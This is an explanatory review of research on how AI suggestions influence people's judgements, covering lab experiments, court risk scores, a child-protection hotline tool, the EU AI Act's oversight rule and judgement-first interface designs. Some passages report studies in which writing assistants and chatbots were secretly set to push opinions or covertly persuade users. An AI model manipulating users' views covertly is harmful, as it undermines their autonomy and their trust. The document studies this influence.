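On the evenly split pictures, participants may simply have learned from a source they trusted. The instructions did not cover these pictures, and an AI that had seemed right most of the time was a reasonable guide. The errors on the other pictures are harder to defend, because participants knew the correct rule and could see the cells. Trust also does not explain all of the results. In the 40-picture experiment, 81 percent of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and those who thought it more accurate did not make more errors.

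The paper describes the influence as "in the long term", but the unassisted phase lasted only 25 or 40 pictures of the same task. There is even less evidence from practice. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

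### Learning from an AI and from other people

People also pick up habits from each other, so an experiment needs human partners to show whether an AI's influence is unusual. Glickman and Sharot made this comparison in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

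Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. The model exaggerated the bias toward "more sad" because the answers were inconsistent. When a model cannot predict which answer a person will give, it makes fewer errors by choosing the more common one. In an extreme test, they trained the model on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time.

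New participants then judged 300 sets. For each set, they answered, saw a partner's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers varied where the partner's answers came from and what they told participants about the source. Each group had about 50 people. The last column shows the answers people gave before they saw the partner's, so it measures what they carried over from earlier sets.

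| Real source of the partner's answers | Source participants were told | Switched when the partner disagreed | "More sad" first answers, from first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant rise (average 51%) |

The "AI" label made people far more willing to switch, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, where the stated source made no significant difference to accuracy. The model judged 66 percent of the sets of faces correctly, and the people whose answers had trained it judged 63 percent correctly. That is a small advantage, though people might reasonably expect software to average 12 briefly shown faces better than a person can.

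The human partners were also less biased, answering "more sad" only 55 percent of the time, so the experiment does not show that people would resist a human partner as biased as the AI. Glickman and Sharot found that both the answers and the label contributed to the growing bias.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one made large errors in both directions. People again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

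The shift was therefore small compared with the algorithm's error, although it grew with exposure. Fifty other people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks and averaged 5 points too high. Participants in the main experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them about equally.

These results fit ordinary learning well. A person who adjusts towards a partner's answers will improve with a good partner and get worse with a bad one, and nobody told participants which kind they had. Glickman and Sharot write that learning the bias of an AI that seems superior "can be considered perfectly rational". The harm comes from having no independent way to check the AI.

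The face and dot experiments measured influence on the next case while people were still working with the partner, so they don't show how long it lasts. A third experiment removed the AI before testing people. It used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, and 85 percent of the program's pictures of financial managers showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man more often when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not change their choices. The researchers tested participants right after they saw the images, not days or weeks later.

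### Physicians who saw the results of their treatments

Participants in those experiments never learned the right answers from an independent source. But physicians often find out whether a patient recovers, which might expose an AI's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The AI's labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70 percent recovered with or without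 it.

Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Drug that worked (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
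| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who only noticed which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right, when in fact that group did better because more of its patients had received the drug.

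To detect the mistake, physicians had to compare only the treated patients, of whom about 19 of 27 in one group and 12 of 17 in the other would recover. Those rates are almost the same, but with so few patients, chance could easily create or hide a gap of 15 percentage points. A physician who assumed that the AI had been tested on many more patients could reasonably have kept some trust in its labels.

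The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered, yet the physicians rated the useless drug at 47 for this group. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that rate without comparing it with the untreated patients. That would be a mistake about the drug more than about the AI, and earlier research found that people often overrate useless treatments for conditions that usually clear up on their own. The labels can account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, but not for the high ratings overall.

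The effect may also have little to do with AI itself. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that they did not present as an AI's work. In the first experiment with physicians, neither attitudes towards AI nor the perceived reliability of this AI predicted who received the drug. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was experimental. The labels also stayed on screen for all 60 patients, so the study measured whether physicians corrected a belief while they could see the labels, not whether the belief lasted after the labels were removed.

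### When feedback works

Clearer feedback can correct people quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some participants had a language model that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

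When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

The physicians also saw a result after every decision, but one patient's recovery could not show whether the AI had labelled that patient correctly. To find out whether the labels were reliable, they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants could tell after a single question that the advice had been wrong. An annotator who never learns the correct label has neither kind of evidence.

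### Opinions after writing with an AI

Many opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so this kind of feedback cannot correct them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

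*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people writing with an assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with its position. In a survey after the task, they were also significantly more likely to say they held that position themselves. The researchers delayed the main survey question to make it less obvious what they were testing. But everyone answered in the same session, so some people may have wanted to be consistent with what they had written.

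Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

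Reading the arguments influenced people less than writing with them, so people were probably not only learning from the arguments. The researchers think people persuade themselves when they put a view into their own text. The warnings also failed, which suggests that trust in the AI was not the main cause. But in the experiments with cell pictures, warnings seemed to reduce inherited errors, perhaps because wary participants could look at the cells again.

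Some changes of opinion outlast the session. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured British people's political opinions after conversations in which GPT-4o openly argued for a position. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial effect remained. Such changes can also be reversed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that when an AI had increased belief in a conspiracy theory by arguing for it, later corrections undid the increase. In both studies, the AI set out its arguments in conversation, so people could have learned from them in the ordinary way.

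A field experiment suggests that subtler influence has much less effect in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. Some people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

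Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have a persuasive conversation.

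This does not contradict the writing experiments, in which everyone had to write about the chosen subject with biased suggestions. People using a chatbot for their own purposes may seldom raise a particular economic policy, so the average effect does not measure the influence of each covert argument. A writing assistant used at work could fall between the two cases. Someone who drafts policy reports with it every day would see its suggestions on the same subject far more often than a casual user, but nobody in these experiments used a biased writing assistant for more than one task.

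## Evidence from courts, child protection and other deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the suggestions and knew the right answers. Field researchers usually have only records of what a system suggested and what someone then decided. If a judge jails most people with high risk scores, the score may have influenced the judge, or the judge may have relied on the same criminal record that was used to calculate the score. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of influence. Researchers also need to know what the judge would have decided in the same cases without the score.

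Courts are the best-studied setting, because many American judges receive a risk score when they decide whether to release someone who has been arrested. These systems are simpler than the ones in earlier sections. Most use traditional statistical formulas rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). But they still give judges a machine-made suggestion about a decision that can put someone in jail.

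### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The clearest way to find out what judges would have decided without a risk score is to withhold it at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial of this kind, from Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond, which lets people go if they sign a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first.

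Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family from the defence lawyer. There were 1,891 cases in the first year.

The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the assessment and 705 of the 948 cases with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall effect. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives counts that show some influence not visible in these totals. The table shows how often the judge required cash bail.

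| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

Seeing the system's recommendation made the judge harsher where it recommended cash bail and more lenient where it did not, and the two shifts cancelled out. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9 percent when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

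Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in this trial followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. "Followed" is misleading because the judge's decisions matched the recommendations about as often when the judge had not seen them.

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. A judge can mistakenly release someone who then misses court, or demand cash from someone who would have turned up anyway. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because the person had no chance to turn up without paying. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

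Because cases were randomly assigned, the two halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would return to court on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one half, the judge must be demanding unnecessary cash bail from more of them. Without the assessment, 51.6 percent of people got a signature bond and came to court, and 23.1 percent got one and missed court. With the assessment, the figures were 51.1 and 23.3 percent. The total error rate, which combines unnecessary cash bail with signature bonds for people who missed court, therefore differed by less than one percentage point.

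Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in the judge's accuracy. But the margin of error based on the raw counts is roughly 7 points either way, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit or harm. It also covers only one county and one risk assessment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following all of the recommendations would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Treating each departure from the recommendations as algorithm aversion would therefore fault the judge for decisions that were better on average.

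A judge who sees scores in half of the cases might also learn how the system works and apply its logic to the other half, as participants in the cell-picture experiments did after working with a biased AI. The trial would then understate the system's influence. In the published version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) assume that earlier cases did not affect later ones in this way, and cite evidence consistent with this assumption.

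### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Few courts withhold scores at random, but many sort them into categories such as low, medium and high risk. This lets researchers use a regression discontinuity design, which compares people whose scores fall just below a cut-off with people whose scores fall just above it. The two groups are nearly the same apart from the label.

Suppose a court labels scores from 1 to 4 as low risk and scores from 5 to 7 as medium, and judges see only the label. They detain these shares of defendants:

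| Score | Label | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 24% |
| 2 | Low | 27% |
| 3 | Low | 30% |
| 4 | Low | 33% |
| 5 | Medium | 43% |
| 6 | Medium | 46% |
| 7 | Medium | 49% |

If each score is equally common, judges detain 28.5 percent of low-risk defendants and 46 percent of medium-risk ones, a gap of 17.5 points. Much of this gap would exist without the labels, because defendants with higher scores tend to have worse records. Within each category, detention rises by 3 points with each step in the score. Between 4 and 5, where the label changes from low to medium risk, it rises by 10 points, so the estimated effect of the label is the extra 7 points.

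The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, and it assumes that nothing else changes there. It also measures how much the label influences judges, not whether they are wrong to rely on it. A judge who sees "medium" but not the score cannot tell that a defendant nearly counted as low risk. If medium-risk defendants are much riskier on average, the judge has a good reason to treat the label as evidence. Defendants just above the cut-off are still worse off, because the categories discard the information that they were close to low risk.

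In 2018, the economist Bo Cowgill applied this approach to Broward County, Florida, which uses a commercial risk score called COMPAS. According to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), he found that a change of risk label affects criminal proceedings even when the underlying scores are close.

The label can also affect the data that researchers later use to test the score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites Cowgill's point that COMPAS scores sometimes guide bail decisions, and that longer pretrial detention influences whether people reoffend. If people lose their jobs because they were detained, and so become more likely to reoffend, a "high risk" label helps produce the outcome it predicts, and the score looks more accurate than it is. The ground truth in the annotation experiments had a similar flaw when reviewers had seen the model's labels.

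*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, another study of Broward County, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, used more than 10,000 court records to compare sentences before and after the introduction of COMPAS. It found that judges confined people labelled low risk much less often than comparable people sentenced before COMPAS, and people labelled high risk much more often. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because the two groups' scores differed. A before-and-after comparison is more easily distorted than a cut-off comparison by other changes in the courts over the same period.

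### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Unlike a risk label, which describes a person, a recommendation specifies what the judge should do. In the crisis-hotline experiment, instructions influenced people much more than flags did, but the two formats also differed in how often they appeared. Albright could separate the effects of predictions and recommendations on real bail decisions because Kentucky introduced them at different times.

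Kentucky's officials gave each defendant up to 24 points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Officials could tell judges the level, but not the points, during a short phone call about bail. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could depart from this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

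Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, the rate rose by 15 percentage points compared with the trend for high-risk defendants.

After June 2011, defendants with 13 points came with a recommendation, but those with 14 did not. Defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of this gap was due to the word "moderate" instead of "high", and part to a quirk of the scoring that made felony convictions more common just above the cut-off. Both were already present before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, which is about 40 percent of the 16 percent release rate among defendants with 14 points.

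The subtraction assumes that judges used the risk levels equally before and after the law, but the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law, based on the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation did not change. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 30 and 40 percent.

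Albright attributes the effect to judges' concern about blame. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, but a judge who followed an official recommendation can share the responsibility with whoever wrote it. As a further check that the effect did not come from judges paying more attention to risk levels, Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new from a "low risk" label on these people, yet the rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

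That result makes it unlikely that judges were simply learning about risk, but avoiding blame is only one of the other possible explanations. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have felt bound to respect it or taken it as a sign of how lenient the state wanted them to be. Departing from it also took slightly more effort than following it. A software suggestion without legal backing might have had less influence.

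Among defendants for whom the law recommended release without money bail, the share who received it rose from 31 to about 46 percent. Judges still went against the recommendation in roughly half of these cases.

Two other studies found that official recommendations influenced decisions. Albright cites David Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their system, although the risk predictions changed at the same time. The other study used arithmetic mistakes in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland, and found that mistaken recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were too low and tended to discount ones that were too high.

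### When judges depart from the score

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. The score influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

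One reason was that judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. This would be a mistake if sentences were meant only to prevent crime, but a judge may also think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same act, and the score does not measure blame. Some departures were harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges also departed from the recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences.

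Judges can also ignore a score for reasons unrelated to automation. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised the tool, and the study attributes the judges' behaviour to organisational causes, such as differing county practices, rather than a general distrust of algorithms. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on four large American courts, also connects judges' use of scores to concern for their own legitimacy. Online participants who label pictures in experiments mostly don't face these pressures.

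How often judges should override a score depends partly on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have used extra information well. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be rearrested. The sample had only 62 judges, so these patterns are only suggestive. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge's departures seem to have helped. The systems and the judges both differed,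 so neither result supports a general rule.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The research supports the first conclusion well for average outcomes, although in Kentucky an explicit recommendation had a large effect on the decisions it targeted. A high rate of overrides is not enough to support the second conclusion, because few of these studies can identify which suggestions were wrong.

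### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to identify some of the wrong suggestions a child-protection tool had given. Workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely it predicts a child is to be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

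After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, for example by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared those that workers saw with those they should have seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, leaving out those that the law required workers to investigate.

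The tool did change which calls workers investigated, though they investigated about 45 percent both before and after its introduction. Of the cases that qualified for a mandatory investigation under the corrected scores, they investigated 71 percent, up from 58 percent before the tool. Part of this increase may reflect the need for a supervisor's approval rather than trust in the score.

Workers' decisions depended on more than the displayed score. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose scores should have been higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Blindly following the score would have made these rates equal. Workers also investigated cases where investigation should have been mandatory about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

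These choices seem to have been good. When social workers visited the families in the 11-to-15 group, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Workers were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all the cases it marked as mandatory. The lower rate suggests that they recognised some of the mistakes. Below the highest scores, however, they did not clearly treat exaggerated scores differently from correct ones. They may have thought an unnecessary visit less harmful than leaving a child in danger. The 57 percent is not a rate of commission errors, because workers would have investigated an unknown number of the wrongly marked cases without the mark.

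Workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong, although De-Arteaga and colleagues describe them as correcting for wrong scores. Someone who paid little attention to the score and judged the call on its merits would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. The worker and the corrected score would then agree because both reflected the family's history. Either way, the wrong score did not replace the worker's own assessment.

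This was possible because workers had the details of the call, which the tool did not use, and could look up the county's records themselves. Those records still showed the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. Workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

Many annotators in the emissions experiment and students in Skitka's simulator made errors even though they had the evidence available. The hotline workers also had practice using such evidence, and they were making decisions about real children. The study cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

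De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well as existing staff, since they might never learn to read the records unaided. The researchers were also unsure whether showing workers the tool's inputs would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

### The EU rule on human oversight

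Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in courts, policing, public benefits and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

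The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses such as courts and public benefits, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest.

The field evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias is a limited safeguard. A Kentucky judge could understand the bias and still find the recommended decision safer for their career. The radiologists who felt compelled to follow up an AI's marks for legal reasons were in a similar position. A right to override helps only if people can use it without being punished whenever an override turns out badly. Another article of the Act comes closer to addressing this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training,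 authority and support.

The hotline study suggests that overseers also need the original evidence, time to read it and enough practice to judge a case without the score. An interface could meet the wording of Article 14 with a warning and an override button without giving overseers any of these. In the warning experiments described earlier, participants who had read that AI makes mistakes still followed many of its incorrect suggestions.

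Organisations will also find it hard to use their own records to show that oversight works. If officials agree with an AI in 75 percent of cases, it may have influenced them heavily or, as in Dane County, very little. Organisations could find out which by withholding the suggestion in a random sample of cases and comparing the decisions. Withholding suggestions does some harm if they are good, so such a test is easiest to justify where their benefit is still uncertain.

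Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Both people start from the same proposed match, unlike the independent verifiers at Statistics Sweden, so they can make the same mistake even when they work separately.

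## Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer

People who check an AI's work usually see its suggestion before they look at the case. Designers can reverse this order by hiding the suggestion until the person has answered. This judgement-first workflow uses the same two steps as most experiments on reliance. In the hotel example, the reviewer would choose an occupation, see the AI's label, and then keep or change the first choice. In the usual suggestion-first workflow, "receptionist" is already on the screen when the reviewer starts reading.

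Judging first could improve or reduce accuracy. A reviewer who noticed the bookkeeping and chose "bookkeeping clerk" has a reason to question the AI when it incorrectly proposes "receptionist". But a reviewer who overlooked the bookkeeping and chose "receptionist" may defend that choice when the AI correctly proposes "bookkeeping clerk". If both effects occur, judging first will raise accuracy when the AI is wrong and lower it when the AI is right. An experiment that reports only average accuracy could miss both effects, because they partly cancel out.

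### Cognitive forcing

Asking people to answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, habitual decisions, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

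Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. In the others it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The researchers tested three forms of cognitive forcing:

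- **On demand:** participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion immediately and others had no AI. Every suggestion came with a short explanation. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

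| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | 64% | 48% | not applicable |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those working without AI. Overall accuracy across all meals did not change. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent.

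Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs. Only about 50 people used each one, so the experiment could have missed a real difference, but it gives no reason to think that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the cognitive forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who relied on user ratings might choose the riskier interface.

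The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is weak, because both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent in the first group and from 9 to 26 percent in the second.

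Cognitive forcing may not always help. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which it made automation bias worse.

### Trainee teachers and misleading advice

To isolate the effect of answering first, researchers need to compare it directly with seeing the AI's answer first. Yan (2026) did this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The main analysis covers 218 of them, because Yan excluded those who failed an attention check or rushed.

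Participants read 12 classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those approved by a panel of experts. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered to speak but took notes and completed tasks. The experts thought silence alone was too little evidence that the student was disengaged. The misleading recommendation presented the silence as a sign of disengagement and emphasised calling on students at random.

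One group judged each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Both groups with AI saw six sound recommendations and six misleading ones.

| | Judgement-first | Suggestion-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

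Yan analysed these results with odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After misleading advice, the odds of a correct answer were 53.5/46.5, or 1.15, in the judgement-first group and 37.3/62.7, or 0.59, in the suggestion-first group. The ratio of the two is about 1.93, where 1 would mean no difference. After adjustment for participants' earlier scores and the order of the scenarios, it was 1.91, with a confidence interval from 1.41 to 2.59. People who judged first were about 1.4 times as likely to be correct, not 1.91 times, since 53.5% is 1.4 times 37.3%.

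Judging first clearly reduced overreliance, with an odds ratio of 0.40 for completely copying misleading advice. When the advice was misleading, people who judged first did about as well as people without AI, while those who saw the suggestion first did worse than people without AI.

When the advice was sound, the odds ratio for a correct answer was 0.82 for judging first compared with seeing the suggestion first, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that judging first did no harm. If 66 percent of answers are correct with the suggestion shown first, the interval implies that between about 54 and 69 percent are correct with judging first, which is anything from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 3. To rule out a serious loss, a researcher would decide beforehand how large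 a loss is acceptable, then recruit enough people to show that the true loss is smaller. Yan says the experiment was not designed to do this.

The two procedures differed in order, and only the suggestion-first group read a prompt to look at the scenario again before giving a final answer. The prompt should have helped people catch bad advice, so it probably does not explain why that group caught less of it.

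### Commitment to a first answer

An experiment with experts shows the downside of judging first more clearly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and marked those at 60 percent or higher with a red triangle.

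The triangles let researchers compare findings on either side of a cut-off, as researchers have done with risk labels in courts. The suggestion-first radiologists reported 20 percent of the findings when the AI's confidence was just below 60 percent, and 48 percent when it was just above. In the judgement-first group, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. The triangle therefore seems to have had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

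The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, including 5 percent of the answers that had differed from the AI's. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as if they had worked alone.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes extra effort. They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when reversals led to better results. But the radiologists had some reason to be sceptical, because only 52 percent of the findings the AI marked were present, according to a majority of the experts who labelled the images.

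Overall accuracy was 91 percent in the suggestion-first group and 90 percent in the judgement-first group, while the AI alone scored 94 percent. On the findings experts were least likely to dispute, the suggestion-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96 percent against 94 percent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 percent against 66 percent). With so few radiologists, these differences are only suggestive, but they match both predictions about judging first.

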